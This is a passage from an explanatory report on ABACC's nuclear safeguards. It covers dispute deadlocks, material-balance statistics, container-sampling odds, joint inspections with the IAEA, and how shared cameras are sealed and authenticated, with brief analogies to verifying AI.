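The treaty is much less detailed about disputes and breaches. The two governments must settle any dispute about its meaning or application through diplomacy, and it provides for no court or arbitrator. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may end it or suspend all or part of it, but must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Either country can also leave on six months' notice without giving a reason.

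### Two against two

The Commission has an even number of members, and the treaty includes no voting rule and no way to break a tie. Under the treaty, the Commission writes its own rules of procedure.

Suppose Argentine inspectors at a Brazilian enrichment plant find that the uranium falls short of the plant's records by slightly more than one significant quantity. The operator says that the missing material is stuck in the pipes and that a set of scales was faulty, but the inspectors don't believe it.

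They report to the Secretariat, where an Argentine and a Brazilian officer evaluate the evidence. Even if the two officers disagree about the cause, the Secretariat has to tell the Commission immediately because there is a discrepancy in the records. The Commission then notifies Brazil, which has to correct the problem. All four members could probably agree to send that notice, because it accuses nobody.

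Brazil replies with the operator's explanation. The two Brazilian members accept it, but the two Argentine members reject it and want the Commission to declare that Brazil has broken the agreement. If the Commission's rules require a majority or a consensus, the Argentine proposal fails and the Commission makes no finding. A chair with a casting vote could break the tie, but whichever country held the chair would then win every dispute about its own plants, and the other would be unlikely to accept that.

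The Argentine government would know the details, since two of its officials sit on the Commission, and it could raise the matter with Brazil through diplomatic channels. In the meantime, ABACC could not put much public pressure on Brazil, because it needs a country's consent to release confidential information about that country's plants.

If diplomacy failed, Argentina could decide that Brazil had committed a serious breach, and the treaty does not require the Commission to agree first. But the only remedies are to suspend or end the agreement. Brazil would probably then bar Argentine inspectors from its plants, so Argentina would lose the inspections that uncovered the shortfall and know less than before. The breach clause is therefore of little use unless trust has completely collapsed.

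Argentina could still turn to the IAEA, which draws its own conclusions and, as NTI notes, can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council. Without the IAEA, a split in the Commission would favor the accused country, because the plant would keep running and the uranium would stay where it was.

Routine inspections would also continue for a while, since the Secretariat chooses inspectors from the existing list and doesn't need a vote for each visit. A longer dispute could do more damage, because the Commission has to approve the budget, new staff and changes to the list. Two members from one country could slowly bring the agency to a halt by withholding approval, without accusing the other side of anything.

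## What does an ABACC inspection check, and how sure can it be?

ABACC's inspectors check whether the nuclear material in a plant matches the plant's records. They can be fairly sure of the answer at a plant they know about, but their methods reveal very little about a plant that a government has kept secret.

Inspection is hardest where uranium is in powder form, because powder is harder to track than finished fuel. An example would be a team of Argentine inspectors visiting a Brazilian factory that makes reactor fuel from uranium powder.

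### The factory's books

The factory keeps its accounts for a material balance area, a zone drawn so that staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. Under the Quadripartite Agreement (text in Centre for International Law, *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991), a country can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors can then measure what enters and leaves that step without studying the machinery inside.

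The factory must keep two sets of records for at least five years. The accounting records list each batch of uranium, with its measurements and movements. The operating records cover how the plant ran, including how the staff calibrated their instruments, took stock, and investigated the cause of any loss.

Brazil uses this information in its reports to ABACC. According to NTI, the reports consist of a regular list of inventory changes, a balance for a longer period such as a year, and a list of the material present on a given date. ABACC passes reports on to the IAEA, normally within 30 days of the end of the month or of the stocktaking. In 2024, ABACC processed 579 reports from the two countries and carried out 95 audits at plants.

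After their briefing in Rio de Janeiro, the inspectors travel to the factory and start with an audit. They take the amount of nuclear material that the previous inspection established, add what has arrived since, and subtract what has left. This gives the book inventory, the amount that should now be in the building. They also compare the factory's books with Brazil's reports, and the accounting records with the operating records.

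A false entry has to agree with other documents, which makes it harder to hide. If the factory understates a delivery, the supplier's shipping papers will show the difference. The IAEA also matches shipments from one site against receipts at another. Inspectors can use a reactor's power output records to estimate how much plutonium should have formed in the fuel.

### Checking the uranium itself

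The inspectors then count the containers and check their labels. They sort the containers into groups with similar contents, called strata, and measure some from each group.

Inspectors take most of these measurements without opening the container. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at known energies, so a portable detector can estimate the enrichment through the container wall, and scales give the weight. For a more accurate result, inspectors take small samples for a laboratory to analyse chemically. Laboratories also make errors, so they check their work by analysing identical samples and comparing results. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* (2025) describes a review of one such exercise involving the laboratories in ABACC's network.

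ABACC has also developed its own way of sampling uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants. Inspectors trap the uranium on small alumina pellets, so they don't have to take away the gas itself. They first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024. That year they also collected 56 environmental samples, which laboratories search for tiny particles of uranium. Particles more enriched than the operator had declared could reveal forbidden work even after the operator had removed the material.

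Seals and cameras save the inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. If they measured a container last year and its seal is intact, they can accept the old result. They also review the camera images for movements that don't appear in the records. They have to ask the plant's operator to move a container or open a valve. The Quadripartite Agreement explicitly bars IAEA inspectors from operating a plant or directing its staff.

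Back in Rio, the inspectors enter their data in ABACC's inspection database. The Secretariat uses their report to prepare an evaluation and sends it to the national nuclear authority, in this case Brazil's. The IAEA sends its own conclusions to ABACC. Under the agreement, the IAEA must state in its technical conclusion for each area how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is.

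### Scheduled visits and surprises

The inspection described so far is a physical inventory verification, the most thorough kind. ABACC also makes shorter visits between these, some with little or no warning, and checks the design of the plants. ABACC gives these figures for 2024:

| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory verifications | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
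| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| **All inspections** | **52** | **60** | **112** |
| Design information visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |

Design information verification means checking that a plant is built the way the government described it. The government has to supply the layout, the capacity and the route that nuclear material takes through the plant, and for a new plant it must do so before any material arrives. Inspectors look for differences, such as an undeclared pipe ahead of the scales that would let the operator remove uranium before anyone weighed it. They have to return when a plant changes, which helps explain why ABACC made 61 of these visits in a year when it had only 75 facilities to cover.

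A physical inventory verification takes place during or just after the operator's own stocktaking, typically once a year, so its timing is predictable. A government that took low enriched uranium after one count might turn it into bomb parts before the next. Interim inspections are meant to catch a loss sooner.

A December count at a fuel factory misses uranium that arrived in March and left in July. Inspectors therefore visit at random times, at short notice, and check whatever is passing through. If the operator couldn't predict which deliveries they would check, those deliveries are fair evidence about the others. ABACC's *Workshop on Inspection Procedures in Manufacturing Plants* (2017) describes training for these inspections at working fuel factories in Resende, Brazil, and Ezeiza, Argentina.

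The operator gets no notice of an unannounced inspection. These made up about 15 percent of ABACC's inspections in 2024. Over its whole history the share is roughly 10 percent, going by the totals Marzo gave in 2025 (more than 350 out of more than 3,500). Nearly all of the unannounced inspections in 2024 were in Brazil, presumably because Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges, which an operator could rearrange fairly quickly to produce more highly enriched uranium.

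Even unannounced inspections are not a complete surprise, because the IAEA must, where practicable, periodically tell ABACC and the government the general periods when it expects to carry them out, as it does for announced inspections. For ordinary routine inspections, it must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice at most other plants.

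### Does the uranium add up?

When the operator has finished counting, the inspectors can calculate the material balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory*

Suppose the imaginary factory began the year with 32,700 kilograms of uranium, received 100,000 kilograms and shipped 95,000 kilograms as finished fuel. It should have 37,700 kilograms left, but the staff can find only 37,500, so the material unaccounted for is 200 kilograms.

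The 200-kilogram discrepancy could have arisen without any theft, because uranium powder collects in filters and pipes and every weighing is slightly wrong. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 0.3 percent as the expected uncertainty for a uranium fuel factory, expressed as a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results scatter. For the 100,000 kilograms that arrived during the year, that is 300 kilograms. If the errors follow a bell curve, a factory where nothing was stolen would have a discrepancy of 200 kilograms or more, as either a loss or a gain, about half the time, and inspectors might be more suspicious of a factory whose books balanced perfectly every year.

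At a reactor, the difference between the recorded and counted fuel should be exactly zero, because the fuel comes in separate, numbered assemblies. If one is missing, either the records are wrong or somebody has moved it.

Inspectors compare this error with one significant quantity, the amount they most want to detect. If the factory's uranium is enriched to 4 percent, one significant quantity is 1,875 kilograms of it, or more than six standard deviations. Inspectors could investigate any apparent loss above three standard deviations, which is 900 kilograms. They would then raise a false alarm about once in 740 balances and would almost never miss the loss of a significant quantity.

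The method works less well in bigger plants, because the error grows with the amount of material while the significant quantity stays the same. A factory with six times the throughput would have a standard deviation of 1,800 kilograms, so the loss of a whole significant quantity could pass for ordinary measurement error. The problem is worse for plutonium. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel is 1 percent, so a plant handling 8 tonnes a year would have a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has a plutonium plant on that scale, which makes ABACC's job easier.

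If a thief removed 200 kilograms from the imaginary factory every year for ten years, no single year would look unusual, but the total would be 2,000 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. Inspectors can respond by adding up the yearly balances. Random errors partly cancel out over time, so the standard deviation for ten years would be about 950 kilograms instead of 3,000, and the loss would be just over two standard deviations, which is suspicious but hardly conclusive. An error from a scale that always read slightly high wouldn't cancel out at all.

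ABACC's inspections rely on a kilogram of uranium being in only one place at a time, whereas a file of AI weights can be copied and kept in several places at once.

### How many containers to measure

A more basic weakness of the balance is that the operator supplies the figures. An operator who had removed 1,875 kilograms of uranium would record it as still there and put something else in the containers. The inspectors have to detect the substitution, and they rarely have time to measure everything.

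Say the 37,500 kilograms in the closing inventory are in 100 identical containers, with 375 kilograms in each. The operator has emptied five of them, which is exactly one significant quantity, and filled them with a harmless powder of the same weight. If the inspectors choose containers at random, their chance of picking at least one fake is:

*1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)*

Here N is the number of containers, r is the number of fakes and n is the number of containers the inspectors measure. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n containers out of N, and C(N − r, n) is the number of those choices that contain no fakes. Dividing C(N − r, n) by C(N, n) gives the chance of missing every fake, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one.

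Suppose five of 100 containers are fakes and the inspectors measure 45. The operator escapes detection only if all five fakes are among the 55 unmeasured containers. The chance of that is 55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96, or about 4.6 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95.4 percent chance of finding a fake. With 20 measurements the chance would be 68 percent, and with ten it would be 42 percent.

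The operator could improve his odds by faking fewer containers, but he would get less uranium. Or he could take a tenth of the uranium from each of 50 containers, which also adds up to 1,875 kilograms. Inspectors would then be more likely to measure a container he has tampered with, with a 97 percent chance if they measure just five. But they would need an instrument that can tell a container that is 90 percent full from a full one, and a quick reading with a portable detector may not be good enough.

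Inspectors therefore combine many rough measurements with a few precise ones. In 2024 they made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment and took 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. The rough measurements are good for finding containers with little or no uranium, and laboratory analysis can detect smaller discrepancies.

The figure of 95.4 percent is also a best case. It assumes that the inspectors choose containers at random, that nobody can swap the containers while they are working, and that the inspectors recognise every fake they measure. If their instrument missed one fake in five, the chance of detection would fall to about 90 percent.

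ABACC's inspectors made an average of about 14 measurements per inspection in 2024 and, based on ABACC's figures, about seven in 2023, far fewer than 45. These low averages may be reasonable, because seals spare inspectors from repeating old measurements and many sites have little material to check. But ABACC's annual report for 2024 doesn't give detection probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate how likely the agency was to catch a diversion at any particular plant.

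Inspections aim to deter, so the chance of detection doesn't have to be near 100 percent. A government may not want to take even a 50 percent chance of international disgrace. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but in its glossary it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

### Six months at Angra 2

Inspections took 543 inspector-days in 2024, much more than in 2023. The main reason was that the operators of the Angra 2 power station, on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state, moved spent fuel from the site's storage pool to a dry store between April and September.

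Spent fuel contains plutonium, and inspectors can check it fairly easily while it is in a pool, but not after the operators close it inside a heavy storage container. Inspectors therefore have to make sure that the right fuel goes into each container and that nobody diverts any on the way. If they lose track of the fuel, they may have to ask the operators to reopen the containers.

ABACC had hoped to do much of this with instruments. In its report for 2023, it described plans to combine automatic monitoring with a minimum number of inspectors. But it used the automatic equipment only partially, and inspectors had to be at the plant almost continuously.

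The Argentine power station Atucha I was also moving spent fuel into dry storage, and ABACC verified the transfers with automatic monitoring, including a laser curtain, which detects anything crossing a plane of laser light. ABACC's effort in Argentina barely changed, from 159 inspector-days in 2023 to 156 in 2024, while in Brazil it rose from 181 to 387. The two power stations differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that good instruments can replace a lot of inspectors.

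ABACC's 2024 report gives two figures for the increase in total inspection effort. In the foreword, Marzo writes that the near-continuous presence at Angra 2 contributed to a rise of nearly 40 percent. The summary on the next page puts the rise at 60 percent and gives 40 percent as the rise in "availability". The tables support the summary, with inspection effort rising from 340 to 543 inspector-days (60 percent) and availability from 874 to 1,222 (40 percent). Marzo seems to have used the availability figure by mistake.

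ABACC doesn't define availability in the report, but it probably includes inspectors' time on preparation, travel and paperwork. ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* counts the days before, during and after inspections together, for a total of 1,136 inspector-days. The difference between that total and the 543 for 2024 therefore doesn't mean that ABACC halved its effort. The two years were similar, as 2021 also had fuel transfers at Angra 2 and included 1,545 measurements, about twice as many as in 2023.

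The work at Angra 2 is probably the closest ABACC has come to watching something around the clock. It took about 200 extra inspector-days over half a year at one site. An agency watching a computer this way all year would need permanent staff or very good instruments, since engineers on loan for a week or two at a time could hardly keep it up.

### What accounting cannot find

Inspectors audit the material a government has declared, at the sites it has declared. If the government has also built a secret plant and supplied it with undeclared uranium, its declared plants can still pass every inspection.

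Argentina kept its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu secret until November 1983. If ABACC had existed in 1982 and had inspected every plant Argentina declared, it might have found every gram of uranium in place. It would have had a chance of discovering Pilcaniyeu only if Argentina had supplied the plant from a declared stock, because that stock would then have been short.

A government with its own uranium mines, as Brazil has, may not need to use its declared stocks to enrich uranium in secret. Under the IAEA's standard agreements for states that accept inspection of all their nuclear material, safeguards don't apply to mining or ore processing. Full accounting starts only when the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Uranium sent secretly from a mine to a hidden enrichment plant would never appear in the accounts.

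The usual remedy is an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information, including about mines, and access to more places. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, 核物質管理センター (2022), lists Argentina and Brazil among the states that had no such protocol in force at the end of June 2020. Lacking a protocol limits what the IAEA will conclude. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol. For 31 states with comprehensive safeguards but no protocol, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union called the protocols "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared material.

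ABACC and the IAEA can both carry out special inspections, including at places outside the normal routine, if they find a government's information inadequate. But they need a reason to be suspicious and some idea of where to look, and the IAEA normally needs ABACC and the government concerned to agree to any extra access. Clues to a secret plant are more likely to come from satellite pictures, purchases of unusual equipment or a defector than from accounting records.

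Accounting also can't detect weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as designing a bomb or testing its conventional explosives, and it can't reveal whether a government that follows the rules today intends to break them later.

In the foreword to ABACC's report for 2024, Marzo reports full compliance by Argentina and Brazil with the Bilateral Agreement, but the summary concludes only that there was "no evidence of non-compliance". The summary is more accurate, because the agreement bans nuclear weapons work everywhere in both countries and the inspectors saw only the plants on their list.

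## What does the IAEA add, and how do the two inspectorates share instruments?

The IAEA's main contribution is a team of inspectors who, unlike ABACC's, owe nothing to the Argentine or Brazilian nuclear industry.

IAEA and ABACC inspectors usually visit a plant together and use many of the same cameras and instruments. IAEA inspectors who rely on a camera ABACC bought have to be sure its pictures are genuine, or their independent check adds little.

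### Joint inspections, separate conclusions

The Quadripartite Agreement, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, gives the IAEA "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in both countries. Article 2 requires the IAEA to work in a way that lets it verify the Common System's findings, and to make its own measurements and observations rather than rely on ABACC's reports alone.

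Article 3 also requires the two agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication, which would be easiest if one accepted the other's work. Article 1 of a protocol to the agreement addresses this conflict by requiring ABACC and the IAEA to work jointly wherever feasible, but to each reach their own conclusions.

Under Article 17 of the protocol, ABACC and the IAEA take samples together from the same randomly selected items, unless ABACC doesn't need any. If the two results for one container differ by more than the usual laboratory error, somebody has made a mistake or cheated. If the agencies had sampled different containers, the difference might only mean that the containers held different material.

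According to *ABACC's System of Nuclear Material Accountancy* (1998), ABACC and the IAEA had carried out almost all inspections jointly since June 1994, three months after the agreement came into force. Peixoto's slides (2010) in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* list both joint and independent unannounced inspections, so either agency can apparently also inspect alone.

The IAEA does less work in Argentina and Brazil because ABACC is there. The parties agree on an estimate of the inspection effort for each plant. This estimate holds only while ABACC keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspections. In setting that effort, the IAEA also considers how effective ABACC is, including how independent the plants' operators are of ABACC's safeguards.

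### What if both countries wanted to hide something?

ABACC's cross-national rule does not protect against collusion between the two countries. In the imaginary Brazilian fuel factory, the operator has emptied five of 100 containers and refilled them with harmless powder. If Argentina knew about this and had agreed to keep quiet, perhaps because it was doing the same at home, ABACC's Argentine inspectors could measure only containers they knew were full and report that all was well.

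The IAEA's inspectors make the plan much riskier. They can measure any of the declared uranium themselves, check the instruments' calibration and get duplicates of samples. If they measured 45 containers chosen at random, they would still have about a 95 percent chance of finding a fake, whatever ABACC's inspectors did.

That protection shrinks if the IAEA saves effort by trusting ABACC. If IAEA inspectors measured only ten containers and accepted ABACC's readings for the other 35, their chance of finding a fake would fall to 42 percent. The agencies can safely divide the work only if the IAEA can check ABACC's readings.

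The IAEA can also act on what it finds, unlike an ABACC Commission split two against two. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, so Argentina and Brazil can never have more than two votes. Under Article 14, the Board can call on ABACC or either government to take any essential and urgent step, even while that step is in dispute. Article 15 goes further and lets the Board report to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board doesn't have to prove that anyone took uranium, but it must first give the government a reasonable chance to reassure it.

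The Bilateral Agreement has no arbitrator, but the Quadripartite Agreement provides for a tribunal of five. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC together choose two members, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect the chair. If one side fails to appoint its members within thirty days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to do it. Nobody can take a finding under Article 15 to the tribunal. The tribunal suits disputes with the IAEA, but it would be awkward for Argentina to use it against Brazil, since the two would have to choose their arbitrators together.

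Less serious problems go to a Liaison Committee, which includes representatives of both governments, ABACC and the IAEA. The committee must also meet quickly if the IAEA thinks ABACC is no longer doing its share. The protocol requires it to meet at least once a year, but ABACC counts the September 2024 meeting in Brasília as the 22nd in the 30 years the agreement had been in force, so the committee seems to have missed some years. The agencies had plenty of other contact, including 28 technical meetings in 2024.

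Argentina and Brazil have some influence over who inspects them. Under Article 8, the IAEA needs their consent, sought through ABACC, for each inspector it proposes. If they later object to an inspector they have accepted, the IAEA must propose someone else. The Board considers the matter only if repeated refusals would impede inspections. Two governments that wanted lenient inspections could therefore reject the inspectors with the toughest reputations, as long as they accepted enough others.

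Argentina and Brazil would find it much harder to corrupt the IAEA than to agree to ignore each other's violations. The IAEA is therefore probably the main reason other countries have to believe ABACC's results, and AI has no equivalent body. But the IAEA receives the two countries' accounting reports through ABACC and shares much of its equipment with it. If the reports or the equipment's data are false, both agencies can be wrong even if they examine them independently.

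### Who controls a shared camera?

ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024, and the IAEA presumably owned most or all of the other 33. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reported that ABACC owned 34 cameras in 2020. The two agencies share surveillance systems under a concept they call joint use, so ownership matters less than it might seem.

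*Four Years of Experience on State of Health (SoH) Remote Data Transmission* (2021), by Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, all on ABACC's staff, describes how the equipment works. ABACC and the IAEA had joint systems at five nuclear power stations and at the Brazilian enrichment plants in Resende and Aramar. The recording unit stores pictures from up to 32 digital cameras on memory cards, and inspectors from both agencies periodically review the pictures.

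Three Argentine reactors also have shared radiation detectors. These reactors can discharge spent fuel while running, sometimes every day, so inspectors can't be there each time. Gamma and neutron detectors between the reactor core and the storage pool count the fuel as it passes, and a computer stores the results.

The agencies share portable instruments as well. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto, 2008) lists among them the HM-5, a hand-held device for checking nuclear material, and an ultrasonic gauge that measures the thickness of a container's wall. Inspectors need the gauge because a thicker wall absorbs more of the uranium's gamma rays, which would distort the reading.

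The two agencies agree on what they plan to acquire before either buys shared equipment. By 2021, they had also written around forty sets of common procedures for using it, Marzo and colleagues report. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) says the guidelines behind these procedures take account of how to divide the cost of shared activities. During the pandemic, the agencies also shared the cost of charter flights for inspectors. But technicians had to cut equipment maintenance to the minimum, according to *Safeguards Implementation by ABACC during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Dias, Lee Gonzalez and Moreno, 2021).

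The IAEA's general rules for sharing equipment with other organisations require everyone involved to sign a joint-use arrangement, including the plant's operator, the national regulator and any regional agency, according to *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (2019), which names ABACC as one such agency. Finch, Hamel and colleagues wrote the paper at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory that also develops safeguards equipment.

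Keith Tolk of Sandia and Manfred Zendel of the IAEA give the fullest account of the rules in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009). Under these rules, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve every arrangement. Specialists must first look for weaknesses in the system as the partners will use it, even if the IAEA has already approved the device. The equipment then stays under an IAEA seal or a common seal, and the partner can't open it unless someone from the IAEA is present. Only the IAEA may approve and install software updates.

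Applied strictly, these rules would leave ABACC with little control over cameras it had paid for. In practice, the arrangement seems more equal, at least for remote repairs. An agency must get the other's authorisation before connecting to a shared system, and the two then do the work together, so neither can change a setting without the other knowing, even on its own camera.

This rule is probably the most useful part of ABACC's experience for anyone designing shared AI hardware. It separates custody from ownership, and it doesn't require the agencies to trust each other's technicians. The drawback is that repairs can be delayed, because the people best able to fix a fault may have to wait for permission.

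### How to trust a camera that someone else could have touched

Tolk and Zendel write that partners often ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that a partner trusted that much could alter the equipment or the data, which would cast doubt on the IAEA's conclusions. IAEA staff must treat the partner as a potential adversary unless the Director General orders otherwise. People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment. Tolk and Zendel say "I don't know" is the only valid answer if the equipment isn't protected well enough.

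They assume the adversary is a government that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and probably has a copy of the equipment to practise on. It may also know about unpublished software flaws. It can make exact counterfeits of a camera's housing, reach every cable outside the protected area, and pick up electromagnetic signals that reveal when an instrument is taking a measurement.

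The first protection against such an adversary is a housing that shows if anyone has opened it. A government could break the housing and fit a perfect copy, so inspectors also need a seal that is hard to duplicate. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes two kinds. Inspectors use a metal seal once and return it to the IAEA, where specialists check that it is the original. A fibre-optic seal, known as COBRA, has a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern after fitting the seal and compare it with a new photograph at each visit. Fibre-optic seals should suit two agencies better, since each can keep a copy of the first photograph and check the seal for itself on the spot.

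The second protection is data authentication, a cryptographic check that a picture came from the right camera at the right time and that nobody has changed it since. The camera calculates a signature for each picture using a secret key kept inside its housing. If anyone alters the picture, the signature no longer matches. The camera must sign each picture before the data leave the housing, because a signature added further down the cable would match whatever picture an adversary had sent.

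In the simplest version of image authentication, the camera and the inspector share a secret key. This works for one agency, but anyone who can check a picture with the key can also forge one. If ABACC and the IAEA both held it, neither could rule out a forgery by the other.

Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by using two linked keys. The camera signs its pictures with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key that can't produce them. Finch and colleagues list the current generation of surveillance cameras as compatible with RAINSTORM, an IAEA data-collection system that uses public-key cryptography. In principle, each agency could then check the pictures without being able to fake them.

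The table sets out some of the ways a host could try to deceive a well-protected camera.

| What the host might try | What should prevent or reveal it |
|---|---|
| Open the camera and alter it | The seal and the housing show damage |
| Replace it with an exact copy | The copy doesn't have the secret key |
| Change a picture afterwards | The signature no longer matches |
| Play back last week's pictures | The time is wrong |
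| Cut the power | The camera switches to its battery and reports the cut |
| Stage a false scene in front of the lens | Inspectors need other evidence, because the picture is genuine |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. Tolk and Zendel describe a similar case in which a government hides a radioactive source or shielding near a detector. The detector works perfectly but signs a misleading measurement. Cryptography can't help here, so inspectors still have to visit, look around and compare the camera's pictures with the plant's records.

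The system also fails if someone else has the secret key. An agency that loaded the key into a camera and kept a copy could sign false pictures that its partner would accept. Both agencies therefore have to be satisfied with a camera before it goes into service.

ABACC and the IAEA normally need people beside a shared camera to certify it, but ABACC's timeline for the early 2020s includes the "first joint remote certification" of one. ABACC's annual report for 2024 doesn't explain the procedure, which would presumably have to show distant staff that the housing was intact and that the camera had the right keys and software. The keys and software are easier to check from a distance, because the camera can send signed answers to questions. To check the housing, the staff would have to rely on a video link or on the person holding the camera.

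Two parties can also share a sensor without sharing the whole device. Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System, which Finch and colleagues describe, splits the signal from an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible. The operator keeps using the instrument as before, and the inspectors receive an exact, authenticated copy of the data. Engineers tested the system at Springfields, a nuclear fuel plant in England. If the operator interferes with the sensor itself, however, both the operator's data and the inspectors' copy are corrupted.

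Tolk and Zendel stress that designers should include such protections from the start, because adding them later is expensive and sometimes impossible. They also warn against showing operators the data too early. If the inspectors' scale read five kilograms too low for a container, an operator who saw the error could declare the lower figure and keep the difference.

### What the cameras send to headquarters

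If a camera breaks down between inspections, inspectors can't be sure what happened in front of it and may have to measure the material again. ABACC and the IAEA therefore proposed in 2014 that their equipment report faults automatically. The system started in 2017 at Angra 2 in Brazil and Atucha 2 in Argentina, with three cameras at each. By 2024 it also covered Atucha 1 and Embalse.

The governments agreed to let the equipment send only "state of health" data, which show whether it is working, although it could also have sent pictures and detector readings. According to Moreira and colleagues, a computer at each plant sends these data twice a day, over an encrypted connection, to a server at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. The server is in a cabinet shared by both agencies and forwards the data to a separate server for each. ABACC and the IAEA then review the data independently.

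The governments wanted proof that no pictures were leaving the plants, so officials from both national authorities can go to ABACC's headquarters and use an auditing computer to examine everything the plants have sent. This is a good solution because it lets the governments check on the inspectors without stopping the warnings the inspectors receive.

It also means that the host can find out when a camera has failed. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary who knows equipment is broken may take advantage of it. The risk may be small if the agencies learn about the fault first and respond quickly, but the auditing computer would still be useful to a government planning a diversion.

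The data are routine. ABACC's first software checked each camera's currents and voltages, including those of the batteries, and raised an alarm if a value went outside its limits. On 2 December 2017, one camera drew 202 milliamperes, just above the 200 limit, and a red line appeared on the screen. Newer software, which ABACC specified in 2019, marks critical events in red and warnings in yellow, and emails staff twice a day.

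The most useful example dates from May 2019, when the fuel-counting equipment at one power station repeatedly reported a serious fault. A technician first worked on it on 13 May, and the last technician login was on 24 May. According to ABACC, replacing the module that collected the detectors' data solved the problem. Without the alarm, the agencies might not have known until the next inspection that their count was at risk.

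Other alarms were much less serious. In March 2021 the fuel-counting equipment at one station reported critical communication failures from the 1st to the 26th. Technicians recognised a known USB driver fault and downgraded the alarms because the system had later recovered all the data. But staff who get used to ignoring an alarm that lasts for weeks could miss a real attack.

The system also records when someone logs in or changes a memory card. On 17 May 2021, for example, it logged that an inspector had downloaded data and changed a card. Each agency can then compare the visits it knows about with the record of who handled the equipment.

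Because the pictures stay at the plant until inspectors collect them, a camera may record a theft weeks before anyone sees the footage. The IAEA receives data from some sites elsewhere in real time, according to its material on surveillance equipment. According to a 2008 presentation by Raffo Caiado on American cooperation with ABACC, the Embalse plant in Argentina was the first to use remote monitoring, which made routine inspections cheaper. But ABACC's report for 2024 still describes the remote link as a way to catch equipment faults.

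Someone also has to visit the plants to install and maintain ABACC's measuring and surveillance equipment. ABACC carried out 17 such technical missions in 2024, about one every three weeks.

### The same software for both auditors

ABACC and the IAEA also audit the plants' records together, using a program that ABACC developed in 2001 and the two agencies officially adopted in September 2004. In 2018 ABACC started work on a replacement, the New Software for Joint Auditing of Records (NSJAR).

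*The New Software For Joint Auditing Of Records ABACC-IAEA* (Dunley and Llacer, 2021) recounts that ABACC presented the concept for the new auditing program to the IAEA in April 2018 and a first version in May 2019. The IAEA then tested it. The agencies agreed to change the reports that the program produces for the IAEA and to adjust inspectors' access privileges to meet each agency's security policies. They began using the program in inspections in February 2020 and have since used it for all their accounting audits.

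ABACC's databases also generate the accounting data that inspectors check during joint audits, according to *Modernization Of ABACC's Accounting Data Bases*. An IAEA inspector may therefore be using ABACC's program to compare a factory's records with figures that ABACC prepared. The IAEA can still check the results independently, because it already has its own copies of the reports and the inspector can see the original records at the factory. If he suspects an arithmetic error in the program, he can redo the calculation himself. He can't check a camera's recording this way, because he can't go back and observe the events.

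The agencies have also relied on the same software for reviewing pictures. Peixoto's 2008 list includes a program called GARS for all plants, and *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello et al., 2021) reports that safeguards inspectorates had used it for more than two decades. A flaw that made GARS skip certain pictures could mislead ABACC and the IAEA in the same way. A second program written by different programmers would protect them better than a second inspector using GARS.

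### Borrowed laboratories

Using national laboratories saves ABACC money, but it leaves the agency dependent on institutions in the two countries it inspects. In 2023 inspectors collected 42 samples of nuclear material for these laboratories to analyse. In 2020 the pandemic delayed some results, mainly by disrupting sample transport.

The network's laboratories take part in comparison exercises organised by the IAEA, and ABACC also works with the US Department of Energy to test their proficiency. These exercises are good at finding careless or badly equipped laboratories but less useful against a dishonest one, which could measure the test samples correctly and lie about the real ones. The IAEA's own sample from the same container is better protection, provided the IAEA has it analysed at a different laboratory.

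After 30 years of working together, the two agencies still don't automatically accept each other's methods. ABACC's alumina-pellet method for sampling uranium hexafluoride passed tests by laboratories in Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Belgium and France, as well as the IAEA's own. Yet in 2024 IAEA staff were still visiting ABACC and its laboratories to discuss what the IAEA would need to approve the method for its own routine use.

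## What happens when a state wants to keep something from the inspectors?

Brazil has hidden its enrichment centrifuges from inspectors since the 1990s, and both the IAEA and ABACC have accepted this. Brazil is now negotiating how much the inspectors may learn about the fuel for a nuclear submarine. Brazil and Argentina have also not joined the Additional Protocol, which would help the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear work. The inspectors got most of what they needed in the centrifuge dispute, but the other two disputes remain open.

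### The centrifuges behind the screens

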